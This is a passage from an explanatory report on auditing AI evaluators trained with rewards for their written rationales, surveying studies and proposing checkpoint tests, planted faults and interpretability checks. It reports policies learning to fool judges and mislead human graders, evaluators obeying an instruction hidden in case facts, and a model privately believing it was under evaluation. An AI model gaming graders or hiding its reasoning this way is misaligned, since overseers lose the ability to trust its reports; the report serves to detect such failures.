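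When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, its share of wins rose by 9 to 14 points under the criteria-based procedure, 4 to 11 under the brief one and at most 2 under the evidence-first one. Asking for reasons by criterion therefore made these judges easier to sway, perhaps because they could count length as completeness. However, the printed criteria-based prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so the criteria may not have guided the decision. The evidence-first judges also declared more ties, so there were fewer wins for a label or padding to affect.

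### Two earlier experiments

Two older studies found that giving reasons first could lower accuracy, but neither settles the question for trained evaluators. In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues trained neural networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A network that chose a label and then explained it was right about 84% of the time, compared with about 82% for a system that explained first. But among correctly labeled cases in a sample of 100, about 64% of the explain-first system's explanations were correct, compared with 35% for the network that explained afterwards.

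In the explain-first system, the part that chose the label saw only the explanation and not the original sentences, so it lost any detail the explanation left out. A modern language model that reasons before its verdict can still refer to the material it is judging. The networks were also far less capable than current models, and they learned by imitating human explanations instead of from a reward.

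Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who did not analyze their reasons. Wilson and Schooler argued that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if those reasons have little to do with their original preference.

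An evaluator could make the same mistake when judging a story or the tone of a reply. But it can usually state and check the flaw in a proof or a program. The students also analyzed their reasons without training or feedback, whereas an evaluator trained on thousands of labeled cases can learn which reasons lead to correct verdicts.

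## Can whoever grades the explanations be fooled by good-looking ones?

Yes, fluent reasoning has led both models and people to accept wrong answers, and some policies have learned to fool the judge that researchers used as their standard of quality. Graders seem harder to fool when they check one reported fault or compare an explanation with an expert's than when they judge the explanation as a whole.

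A rationale reward depends on the meta-judge's grades, so it can favor sound reasoning only as far as the meta-judge can recognize it. If a meta-judge passes 90% of sound rationales and 40% of unsound ones, sound reasoning earns more reward. But if the evaluator finds a style that gets 95% of its unsound rationales passed, unsound reasoning earns more, and training makes it more common.

Rewarding correct verdicts as well as good explanations gives some protection. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right verdict 90% of the time and its explanations score 0.9, while polished but unsound reasoning leads to the right verdict 60% of the time and its explanations score 0.95. If the two rewards are multiplied, sound reasoning earns 0.81 on average and unsound reasoning earns 0.57. The protection disappears on easy cases, where both kinds of reasoning lead to the right verdict and the polished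 explanation still scores higher. The evaluator's reasons could then get worse while its verdicts stay accurate.

### Judges that see the reasoning behind an answer

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested whether judges do better when they can read how a model reached its answer. Judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with its reasoning. They replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, and only "certain" counted as accepting the answer.

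In one setting, Qwen3-32B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 35.6% right. Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of the answers when it saw only the answers, and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning. Its agreement with the truth fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The table shows this and other results on the same dataset, in percent.

| Judge | Model that answered | Accepted, answer only | Accepted, with reasoning | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, with reasoning |
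|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 63.8 | 93.6 | 54.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B | 51.8 | 56.8 | 74.6 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 55.8 | 35.4 | 63.4 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 18.8 | 75.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.8 | 91.6 | 88.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.8 | 69.8 | 90.0 | 55.8 |

The stronger judges could find a weak model's mistakes by reading its reasoning. But DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge that read it, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. A meta-judge may therefore need to be clearly more capable than the evaluator it grades.

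The published rates also show two kinds of failure. With Qwen3-32B's reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 57%, but it also accepted 99% of right ones, up from 76%. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, did not fall, so the reasoning had mainly lowered its threshold for accepting an answer. With DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning, GPT-4o accepted 87% of wrong answers, up from 17%, while its acceptance of right ones hardly changed. Its d′ fell from about 2.5 to 0.7, which means it lost much of its ability to tell them apart. Adjusting the threshold could help Qwen3-8B but would not restore GPT-4o's lost ability.

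Tu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can mislead because it stays consistent after an early mistake. When asked about the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video, one model placed the song on the wrong album and then built a plausible story around the wrong name.

On easy questions, the same leniency can look like an improvement. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of GSM8K problems correctly. When it then judged those answers with the reasoning visible, it accepted 99% of them, and its agreement with the truth rose to 94.6%, from 75.2% without the reasoning. On a set of harder mathematics problems with 70 right answers and 70 wrong ones, seeing the reasoning lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

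These judges had to answer immediately, and reasoning first might have made them harder to mislead. They also judged answers rather than reasons. Still, a meta-judge that accepts a wrong verdict after reading the rationale is unlikely to give that rationale a low grade.

### False sentences and irrelevant ones

Tu and colleagues also inserted four sentences of general knowledge into the reasoning, such as "the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days." They then made the sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. Neither version affects whether the answer is right. The table gives the share of answers each judge accepted when the sentences came at the start. In this test, 44.8% of the answers were right.

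| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true sentences added | One made false | All made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 58.8 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 13.4 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

(The printed text for the last column leaves one of the four sentences true, perhaps because two versions swapped labels.)

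The inserted sentences affected most judges more by interrupting the explanation than by being false. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell 43 points, and true but irrelevant sentences account for 30 of them. The stronger judges reacted to the insertions but drew the wrong conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, then rejected almost every answer, right or wrong. Llama-3.1-8B barely reacted to the insertions.

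Qwen3-8B also accepted more of the answers when the true sentences came at the end (86.0%) than when they came at the start (61.0%). A meta-judge with the same tendency would be more likely to accept a bad claim that comes late in a rationale.

### People and persuasive answers

An earlier experiment tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two models. One answered questions about long stories and gave an argument for each answer, and the other wrote programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes for each program. The table gives the share of wrong outputs they accepted.

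| Task and training reward | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model based on people's judgments of arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, reward model based on general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The trained models were hardly more accurate than before. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. Models trained with a reward for actual correctness misled people far less often.

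Later work changed the interpretation of these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models had never seen the stories, so they could reward arguments for sounding right but could not check them against the text. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these excerpts lacked enough information to answer the question.

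The researchers repeated the training with one of the two story reward models. They gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the model learned little because text was missing, but the original drop in accuracy also depended on other parts of the setup. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the tests on people.

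The original researchers defended the design as realistic in a reply included in *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many developers shorten their training texts, and that people with little time cannot check a long article either.

People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, which the critique does not dispute. But the story experiments are weak evidence that ordinary training with human feedback has this effect, and better evidence of what happens when a grader cannot see the material that an explanation describes. A meta-judge that reads only the rationale, without the answers under comparison, would also be unable to see that material.

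### Similar agreement, different policies

Developers often check a grader by measuring how well it agrees with a trusted one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows that this agreement may reveal little about how well the grader performs in training. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave only a score, while others reasoned first. Each Qwen3 judge then supplied the reward for training policies, and the gold-standard judge scored the results. The table shows agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

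| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold standard's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the gold standard | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasons first, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasons first, also imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons first, also imitated the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

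All of these judges eventually gave high scores to the policies they had trained, but the gold standard scored those policies highly only when the judge had learned to imitate its reasoning. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet only one produced policies that the gold standard scored highly.

The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of the high-scoring policies and found that it had learned to deceive the gold standard instead of writing better answers. Rewriting the gold standard's instructions did not solve the problem. The policy, based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, also fooled GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On that benchmark's creative writing tasks, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

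One explanation is that the judges that imitated the gold standard's reasoning also picked up its blind spots, so answers that fooled them fooled the gold standard too. Agreement tests would miss these blind spots because they use ordinary answers, while training steers models toward unusual ones that score well. Tests of meta-judges have the same limitation. People nearly always agreed with the grader used by Kong and colleagues, but the rationales they judged came from models that had not yet been trained on its grades.

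### Checking a reported fault

A meta-judge has an advantage over the evaluator because it only has to check a reported error in one place, not search a whole argument for errors. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured the difference with gpt-oss-120b on research-level proofs. They used AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random bad item as worse than a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when judging whether a proposed error was real and serious. The two scores are not fully comparable, since some proposed errors may be easy to dismiss.

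Testing the complete system avoids this problem. One model splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and proposes errors in each. Another model classifies each proposed error as unreal, minor or substantial, and the system rejects the proof if it is confident enough that any one error is substantial. The table gives the share of invalid proofs rejected on three sets of mathematics problems, with the confidence threshold set so that the system rejects at most 5% of valid proofs.

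| Method | Putnam100 | H2V | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the whole proof | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| Propose errors, then check them | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| The same, with a trained checker | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

Separating the two jobs helped on all three sets, but the checker can only assess errors that the first model proposes. On FirstProof-Eval, the best system still passed about 38% of invalid proofs. Allowing it to wrongly reject 10% of valid proofs raised the share of invalid ones it rejected to only 62.7%. One likely reason is that the first model often hadn't proposed the real error. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier has the same limitation.

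Checking also becomes less reliable as the number of proposed errors grows. If a checker mistakenly confirms 2% of invented errors, and each mistake is independent, a valid proof with 20 invented errors has a 33% chance of being rejected (1 − 0.98²⁰). In Nie and colleagues' system, the proposing model was not rewarded when the checker confirmed an invented error. An evaluator trained on a meta-judge's grades would be, so the 0.90 may not hold in training.

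The advantage also depends on the checker's ability. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), people answered multiple-choice questions, compared two other people's answers, or compared two such comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66.3% for answering, 82.5% for comparing answers and 90.6% for judging comparisons. A majority vote among five answers was right 81.8% of the time, so part of the gain came from seeing more attempts. Across five subjects with only 64 questions each, people who judged comparisons beat this kind of vote by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points.

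Small models from 2024 gained much less. On mathematics problems that it often got wrong, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% and then 35.2%. When it was given one right and one wrong answer to a difficult question, it reached the right one only 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it reached the right one only 1.1% of the time. A meta-judge that cannot work out the right answer may therefore be unable to tell which of two critiques is sound.

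### Comparing reasons with an expert's

Grading an explanation is easier when the grader has an expert's reasons, because it can compare two texts instead of judging the original work. For example, the proof grader in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* only has to look for the defect that an expert found.

Open grading leaves more room for style to affect the score. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a reward that averages six scores for how specific, actionable, important, faithful, comprehensive and constructive a critique is. A critique of a nonexistent fault can still be specific, actionable and constructive. If the grader doesn't notice that the fault isn't there, the critique may also score well on the other three.

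Matching works only as well as the experts' list of errors. The proof grader is told to treat the known errors as "correct and complete", so a verifier gets no credit for finding a real error that the experts missed. Kong and colleagues make one allowance for this. Once a verifier has found the first fatal error, they do not count its complaints about later steps as false, presumably because everything after a broken step is in doubt.

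Expert reasons are also expensive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. They trained a "MetaCritic" on those critiques to predict the key points that a good critique of any pair should cover. It then labels each point as matched (m), missing (u) or incorrect (e), and scores the evaluator's critique as

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

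A critique that matches three of five key points and omits the other two scores 6/8, or 0.75. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of omitting it, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. An invented claim about something outside the five points does not lower the score.

Evaluators trained this way improved on all seven benchmarks tested. But for the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, the list of key points is a model's prediction. The MetaCritic learns to make better lists for those pairs by ranking critiques with right verdicts above critiques with wrong ones, so it could come to favor points that merely tend to accompany right verdicts. It also starts from the same base model as the evaluator, so the two may share some weaknesses. Li, Wang and colleagues limit the damage by giving credit for reasons only when the verdict matches the human label, but an evaluator whose verdict matches can still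 earn extra reward for bad reasons if it fools the MetaCritic.

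## How would an auditor detect the divergence?

An auditor can detect the divergence by testing checkpoints, copies of the evaluator saved at different points in training, on the same labeled cases. The warning sign is a rationale score that keeps rising after verdict accuracy has started to fall. To show that the rationale reward caused the fall, the auditor also needs a second training run that differs only in that reward.

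### The basic audit

1. Obtain the saved checkpoints and the exact definition of the reward, including the meta-judge's instructions.
2. Freeze a labeled test set that the developer has never used for training or for choosing between checkpoints.
3. Run every checkpoint on the same items with the same settings, and plot verdict accuracy and rationale score against training time.
4. Do the same for a control run with the same starting model, data and number of updates but no rationale reward.
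5. Report how much good work each checkpoint accepts and how much bad work it rejects, as well as overall accuracy.
6. Grade the rationales again with a meta-judge that played no part in training.
7. If accuracy and the rationale score diverge, run further tests to find out why.

The auditor should read the reward from the training code where possible, because papers can misprint it, as *Think-J* apparently did.

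Developers often log rewards during training, as Wang and colleagues did for both of their runs. Those curves are a useful start, but they can't replace a frozen test set because they come from data the evaluator was learning from. An auditor also needs to plot both measures. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose, but the share of all cases with a right verdict and sound reasons fell from 44.5% to 40.1%.

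An evaluator may also give no verdict, for instance because it reaches its length limit while still writing its rationale. The auditor should count these cases separately. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested programs that check mathematical answers on correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. One program returned a verdict on only 87.3% of them but accepted every one it judged. Another judged them all and accepted 95.2%. The first program looks better if the auditor ignores missing verdicts and worse if the auditor counts them as errors.

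An auditor should also break the results down by type of case, because overall rates can hide a pattern. The first program accepted 16.0% of answers that were off by one. It accepted all of them when the right answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller, because it tolerated any error of up to a ten-thousandth of the answer.

A new meta-judge helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the one used in training. Wang and colleagues compared two graders, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1, whose scores for a range of models were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.983). But both graders were matching reasons to the same human lists, which is an easy task, and the general-purpose models being scored had not been trained on either grader's scores. On harder judgments, graders may agree because they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were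 worth only about two independent votes. Experts should therefore also grade a sample of the rationales, without knowing which checkpoint produced each one.

### Planting a known fault

To find the cause of a divergence, the auditor can insert one serious error into a piece of sound work and have the evaluator judge both versions. *C2-Faith* (2026) builds test items this way. It starts with reasoning that has at least five steps, all labeled correct, and has a language model rewrite a middle step so that it looks plausible but doesn't follow from the step before. All three judges in the study caught the same 79.8% of these faults, and at least one judge missed each of the rest.

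The auditor should record the verdict and the rationale separately.

| | Rationale identifies the fault | Rationale misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes as it should | The evaluator found the fault and acted on it | Something the rationale omits affected the verdict |
| Verdict stays the same | The reasons and the verdict have come apart | The evaluator missed the fault |

If a reward has improved the reasons without improving the verdicts, later checkpoints should more often identify the fault but leave the verdict unchanged. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) found this kind of gap in seven general-purpose models that decide legal questions. When asked, the models correctly named the statute or precedent behind a verdict in 66.7% to 100% of cases. But when the researchers changed that authority, the verdict changed in only 0% to 21.7% of cases on one benchmark,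 CaseHOLD, and in 30.0% to 76.7% on two others. Five of the models also followed an instruction hidden in the case facts 73.3% to 96.4% of the time, so the verdicts responded more readily to that instruction than to the cited law.

A similar test by Sun and colleagues changed an important fact in one answer but scored only the rationale. With their method, the share of Qwen3-8B's rationales that responded to the change rose from 87.2% to 93.4%. An auditor would also need to know whether the verdicts responded.

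When the verdict and the rationale both respond to a planted fault, the evaluator can find that kind of fault and act on it. This doesn't prove that the written reason produced the verdict, because both may come from the same unwritten judgment. The test also covers only the kinds of fault the auditor thought to plant. Some items should contain a harmless edit instead, such as 0.5 in place of 1/2, so that an evaluator can't pass by criticizing everything.

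### Asking a blind reader for the verdict

The auditor can also delete the verdict from a judgment, along with any sentence that announces it, and ask a person or another model to infer the verdict from the remaining reasons. The reader doesn't see the original work and so can't judge the case independently.

Suppose readers can infer 95% of an early checkpoint's verdicts from its explanations, but only 80% of a later one's. The later evaluator more often argues for one answer and chooses another, as happened when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons. If the readers' choices match the trusted labels 83% of the time and the evaluator's match 77%, the evaluator is sometimes arguing for the right answer and then choosing the wrong one. If the readers make the same mistakes as the evaluator, the arguments are wrong.

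If a reader can infer the verdict from the stated reasons, the verdict fits those reasons, but the reasons may still be false. *RAudit* (2026), a method for auditing a model's reasoning without knowing the right answer, has the same limit. It can detect a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning, but it can't correct reasoning that is consistently biased. In 51 of its test cases about cause and effect, no intervention corrected any model's error. The reader's ability also matters, since stronger judges caught models giving in to social pressure where weaker judges missed it.

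A reader may also guess the verdict from a rationale's warm words about one answer, even if the reasons given don't support that verdict. The auditor can check for this by having a model rewrite the rationales in neutral language and then repeating the test.

### Comparing verdicts with and without the rationale

Another test compares the verdict each checkpoint gives immediately with the one it gives after writing its reasons. If both are equally accurate, the written reasons probably contribute little. If the immediate verdicts are more accurate, writing the reasons is doing harm. If the later verdicts are more accurate, writing the reasons helps, although the benefit may come from the extra computation and not from the content.

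This comparison is weakened by the fact that an evaluator trained to write first may do badly at immediate verdicts simply because it has little practice giving them. The auditor can avoid this problem by swapping rationales between an early and a late checkpoint, so that each gives a verdict after reading the case and the other's rationale. If accuracy falls with the late rationale, whichever checkpoint gives the verdict, the loss comes from the reasons. If it falls when the late checkpoint gives the verdict, whichever rationale it reads, the loss comes from the step between reasons and verdict. Small differences mean little, because each checkpoint may still handle the other's writing less well than its own.

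### Reversing the order of the answers

For an evaluator that compares two answers, the auditor should present each pair in both orders. If the evaluator picks the same answer consistently when the order is fixed but a different one when the order is swapped, the order affected the verdict. If swapping the order changes more verdicts at later checkpoints while the rationale score rises, the evaluator may be writing better arguments for whichever answer is in the position it favors.

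Testing each pair in only one order can miss this. The first stage of Sun and colleagues' training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 65.2% to 68.5% in the original order, but the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose only from 53.6% to 53.8%.

Consistency is also easy to mistake for accuracy. After both stages of training, Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict in both orders on 81.4% of pairs, up from 67.9%. It was right both times on 62.9%, up from 53.6%. The difference between these figures is the share it got wrong both times, which rose from 14.3% to 18.5%. An evaluator that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, so comparing verdicts across the two orders can't detect that bias.

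### How many items does the audit need?

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when accuracy hasn't changed. These correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the standard normal curve.

If each checkpoint judges a separate sample, the number of items per checkpoint is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

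where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This gives 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900 items for each checkpoint.

Using the same items for both checkpoints is usually much cheaper, because items that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. Let D be the share of items that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong, and let Δ be the fall in accuracy. Then

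n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − Δ²)]² / Δ²

If the checkpoints differ on 10% of items (D = 0.10) and Δ = 0.03, about 870 shared items are enough. If they differ on 20%, the number doubles to about 1,740. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on about 34%, and testing both on the same items would not reduce the number needed.

To analyze the results, the auditor counts the items that went from right to wrong (L, for lost) and from wrong to right (G, for gained). McNemar's test uses

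z = (L − G) / √(L + G)

and treats a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 as evidence of a change. A typical result for 870 items would be 57 lost and 30 gained, which gives z = 27/√87, or 2.9.

Detecting a smaller loss takes far more data, about 7,800 shared items for a one-point fall if the checkpoints still differ on 10% of them. Each rate measured separately also needs enough items of its own. If half of the 870 items contain flawed work, the rejection rate must fall by at least about 4.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

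### Reading four checkpoints

The table shows an invented audit of an evaluator that accepts or rejects work. The test set has 1,000 sound items and 1,000 flawed ones. The training run rewarded both verdicts and rationales, and the control run rewarded only verdicts.

| Training step | Rationale score, training grader | Rationale score, new grader | Sound work accepted (%) | Flawed work rejected (%) | Accuracy (%) | Control run's accuracy (%) |
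|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 76 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 82 | 80 | 81 | 79 |
| 400 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 84 | 74 | 79 | 80.5 |
| 600 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 85 | 69 | 77 | 81 |

An auditor who compared only the start and end of training would see accuracy rise from 74% to 77% and the training grader's score rise too. The checkpoints in between show that accuracy peaked at 81% and then fell while the grader's score kept rising.

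Suppose that between steps 200 and 600 the evaluator lost 140 items and gained 60. Then z is 80/√200, or 5.7. The auditor chose step 200 because its accuracy was the highest, so part of its lead may be luck. To allow for this, the auditor divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the six possible pairs of the four checkpoints, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 2.64. The observed z of 5.7 is still well above it.

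The control run suggests that the rationale reward caused the fall, because accuracy without it kept rising to 81%. But z reflects only the choice of test items, and accuracy can also change when a training run is repeated with a different random seed. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of one point, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. The four-point deficit at the end would still be unusual, but the two-point lead at step 200 could easily be due to chance. Several runs with the reward and several without it would show whether it helped early on.

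An auditor can see what went wrong by checking separately how often the evaluator accepted sound work and how often it rejected flawed work. After step 200, it accepted slightly more sound work but rejected much less flawed work. If 90% of the test items had been sound, its overall accuracy would have risen from 81.8% to 83.4%, and an auditor who checked only that figure would have missed the problem. Balanced F1 would also have revealed it, because that score falls when the two rates move apart.

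The evaluator became more lenient, but that explains little of its drop in accuracy. Its sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.76 to 1.53, so even the best threshold would raise its final accuracy on this test set only to about 77.8%. The new grader's scores stopped rising soon after step 200, which suggests that the later gains came from exploiting the training grader.

An auditor could look for the source of the lost accuracy by having each checkpoint give verdicts after reading the other's rationales. If the step-200 checkpoint were right 77.5% of the time with the step-600 rationales, and the step-600 checkpoint were right 80.5% of the time with the step-200 rationales, most of the loss would come from the later rationales. The training grader gave those rationales higher scores, but they led to less accurate verdicts.

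The developer could go back to the step-200 checkpoint, but that checkpoint needs a fresh test before use. Its 81% score is probably a little too high because the auditor chose it as the best of four checkpoints.

### When the labels are wrong

Trusted labels contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that about 20% of the 800,000 step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues are wrong, as are the annotations for 62% of a sample of database-query problems. Random mistakes make a real loss look smaller. If a share q of the labels is right and the evaluator's true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy for a two-way verdict is

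qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

With q = 0.9, a true fall from 80% to 77% appears as a fall from 74.0% to 71.6%. Detecting it would take about 1,360 shared items instead of 870.

Systematic labeling mistakes are worse, because they can make an evaluator look less accurate when it has become more accurate. Suppose annotators mislabeled 100 of 1,000 pairs by preferring the longer answer. An early checkpoint copies all 100 mistakes and gets 765 of the other 900 pairs right. A later checkpoint judges 80 of the 100 mislabeled pairs correctly and gets 792 of the others right. True accuracy rises from 76.5% to 87.2%, but agreement with the labels falls from 86.5% to 81.2%. If the rationale score also improved, the results would look like the divergence the auditor is trying to detect.

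When only two verdicts are possible, experts can resolve this by rechecking only the items on which the checkpoints disagree, about 87 in the 870-item example. The checkpoints are both right or both wrong on the rest, so those items can't affect the difference in their accuracy. Experts should judge the disputed items without seeing the old label, either verdict or any rationale, because a persuasive rationale could sway them. They should also have more time or better tools than the original annotators, such as the ability to run code.

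Some cases will remain in dispute, and the auditor should show how much the result depends on them. Suppose the experts confirm 49 losses and 26 gains and can't settle the other 12. The fall is clear if the auditor leaves those 12 out (z = 2.7), but not if the auditor counts them all as gains (z = 1.2).

An auditor can also avoid disputed labels by building items whose right verdict is known in advance. Xin's rewritten answers are correct by construction, so any rejection is a mistake. This method works well for arithmetic and for planted errors in code, but it doesn't work for deciding which of two stories is better.

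### When the test is easier than real use

A frozen test set can also miss a loss that matters in practice. Suppose an evaluator's accuracy falls from 60% to 45% on hard cases and stays the same on easy ones. If hard cases make up 10% of the test set but 40% of real use, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points on the test set and 6 points in real use.

As a policy improves during training, its outputs become harder for the evaluator to judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the evaluator accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, using the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one.

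The test set should also include simple tricks for fooling the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that gave judges a single symbol or a generic opening phrase in place of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these empty replies and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. A policy that discovers such a reply will produce it often, even if ordinary test sets never include that reply.

An evaluator that is accurate on fixed cases may still train a poor policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), creative-writing evaluators that reasoned before judging were more accurate on a fixed test at every size studied, but they often trained worse policies than those that didn't. In *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues identify three ways researchers validate a verifier: agreement with human labels, the quality of the policy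 it trains, and its behavior when something searches for inputs it scores wrongly. The basic audit covers only the first. An auditor with enough computing power could train one small policy with the step-200 checkpoint and another with the step-600 checkpoint, then have experts compare the results.

### Can interpretability tools test the stated reasons?

All of these tests examine an evaluator's inputs and outputs. Interpretability tools examine its activations, the numbers that represent its internal state while it runs, and may reveal a consideration that the rationale omits.

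Anthropic has given higher priority to monitoring tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models may be doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these tools.

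*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates activations into text. A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Other methods corroborated these findings.

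Another tool, the J-lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary work on an improved version, the J++ lens, which more reliably picked up intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning.

In the advertising example, an auditor with access to the evaluator's activations could read them just before it starts writing. If descriptions of those activations mention emoji but the rationale mentions only the missing product name, the auditor has reason to suspect the rationale. The auditor could then remove the emoji and repeat the judgment to test whether they affected the verdict. Comparing checkpoints could show whether this kind of mismatch grew as the rationale score rose.

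Without that second step, the descriptions can't show whether the emoji affected the verdict. An evaluator may register the emoji without using them, just as Qwen3-235B mentioned authors' ethnicity in its rationales with little overall effect on its choices in the cue tests. The descriptions may also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative as training went on. An auditor who accepted them because they sounded plausible would make the same mistake the audit is meant to catch.
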